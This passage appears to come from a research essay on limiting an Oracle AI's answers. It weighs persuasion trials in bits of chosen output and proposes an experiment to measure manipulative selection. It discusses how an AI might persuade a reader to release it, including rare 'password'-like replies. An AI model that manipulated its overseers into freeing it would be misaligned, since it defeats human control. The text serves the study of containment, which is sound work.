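Each of these experiments shows how far a particular influencer moved people with a given number of bits. A better influencer might have moved them further, so the results can prove that a small message is enough to move people but not that it is safe.

An average also doesn't show how the effect is spread across readers. A mean shift of 10 points could come from every reader moving by 10, or from one reader in ten moving from 0 to 100 and the rest not moving. If the worry is that an Oracle will talk a reader into releasing it, the reader who moves furthest matters more than the average. Most of the trials also didn't test whether people would have rejected the influence if they had known how it worked, so they measured steering in general, including cases where people changed their minds because they had learned something true.

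Testing Armstrong's short lists would require keeping the question fixed and varying the number of allowed answers over a wide range, which no published experiment seems to have done. Shortening the AI's replies to 55 words doesn't test them, because it still leaves about 2²⁷⁵ possible replies in ordinary English.

One part of the 2025 trials tested how much choosing among replies adds to persuasion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Choosing one of 12 replies takes 3.6 bits, or about 25 bits over a typical conversation of seven turns. For two versions of Llama, this selection added 2.3 points to the effect. For commercial models, which wrote 12 replies per turn in one study and 20 in another, it added about 0.6 points. The gain was perhaps smaller because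 their replies were more alike. All the replies came from a model already set up to persuade, so the comparison doesn't show how far selection can depart from default answers.

If the persuasiveness of replies follows a bell curve, and the second model stays equally good at recognising the best ones, the gain grows very slowly as the list gets longer. Choosing from a million replies would add only about three times as much as choosing from 12, or 7 points for the Llama models. But if one reply in 100,000 works like a password, a list of a million will almost certainly contain it, while a list of 12 almost never will. The existing data cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

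An experiment to do so could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose a decision with real consequences, such as which of two charities receives a participant's bonus, and collect a large stock of answers from a trusted source, all about 100 words long.
2. For each participant, they draw N of these answers at random, where N is 1, 4, 16, 256 or 4,096.
3. An AI that has learned from earlier participants' reactions picks the answer most likely to lead to a particular choice.
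4. The researchers compare the choices at each value of N with those at N = 1, where the AI has no control.
5. They then tell participants how the AI picked the answer and let them change their minds. The number who do so gives an estimate of manipulative influence.

Detecting a difference of three percentage points in an evenly balanced choice would take about 4,400 participants for each value of N, or 22,000 in all. That is less than a third of the number in the 2025 trials. A second version should use a choice that only 1% of people make after reading a default answer. A list of 16 could in principle raise that to 16%, and an experiment on balanced choices would not show how close a real persuader can get to that figure.

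The AI in this experiment might still overlook the most persuasive answer on the list. With a fixed list of 16, the researchers could find that answer themselves by testing each one on a separate group of 4,400 people, about 70,000 in total. They would then know roughly how far the most persuasive answer moves the average reader, but not how far the AI could move readers by matching answers to individuals. The same test on a list of a million answers would take 4.4 billion people.
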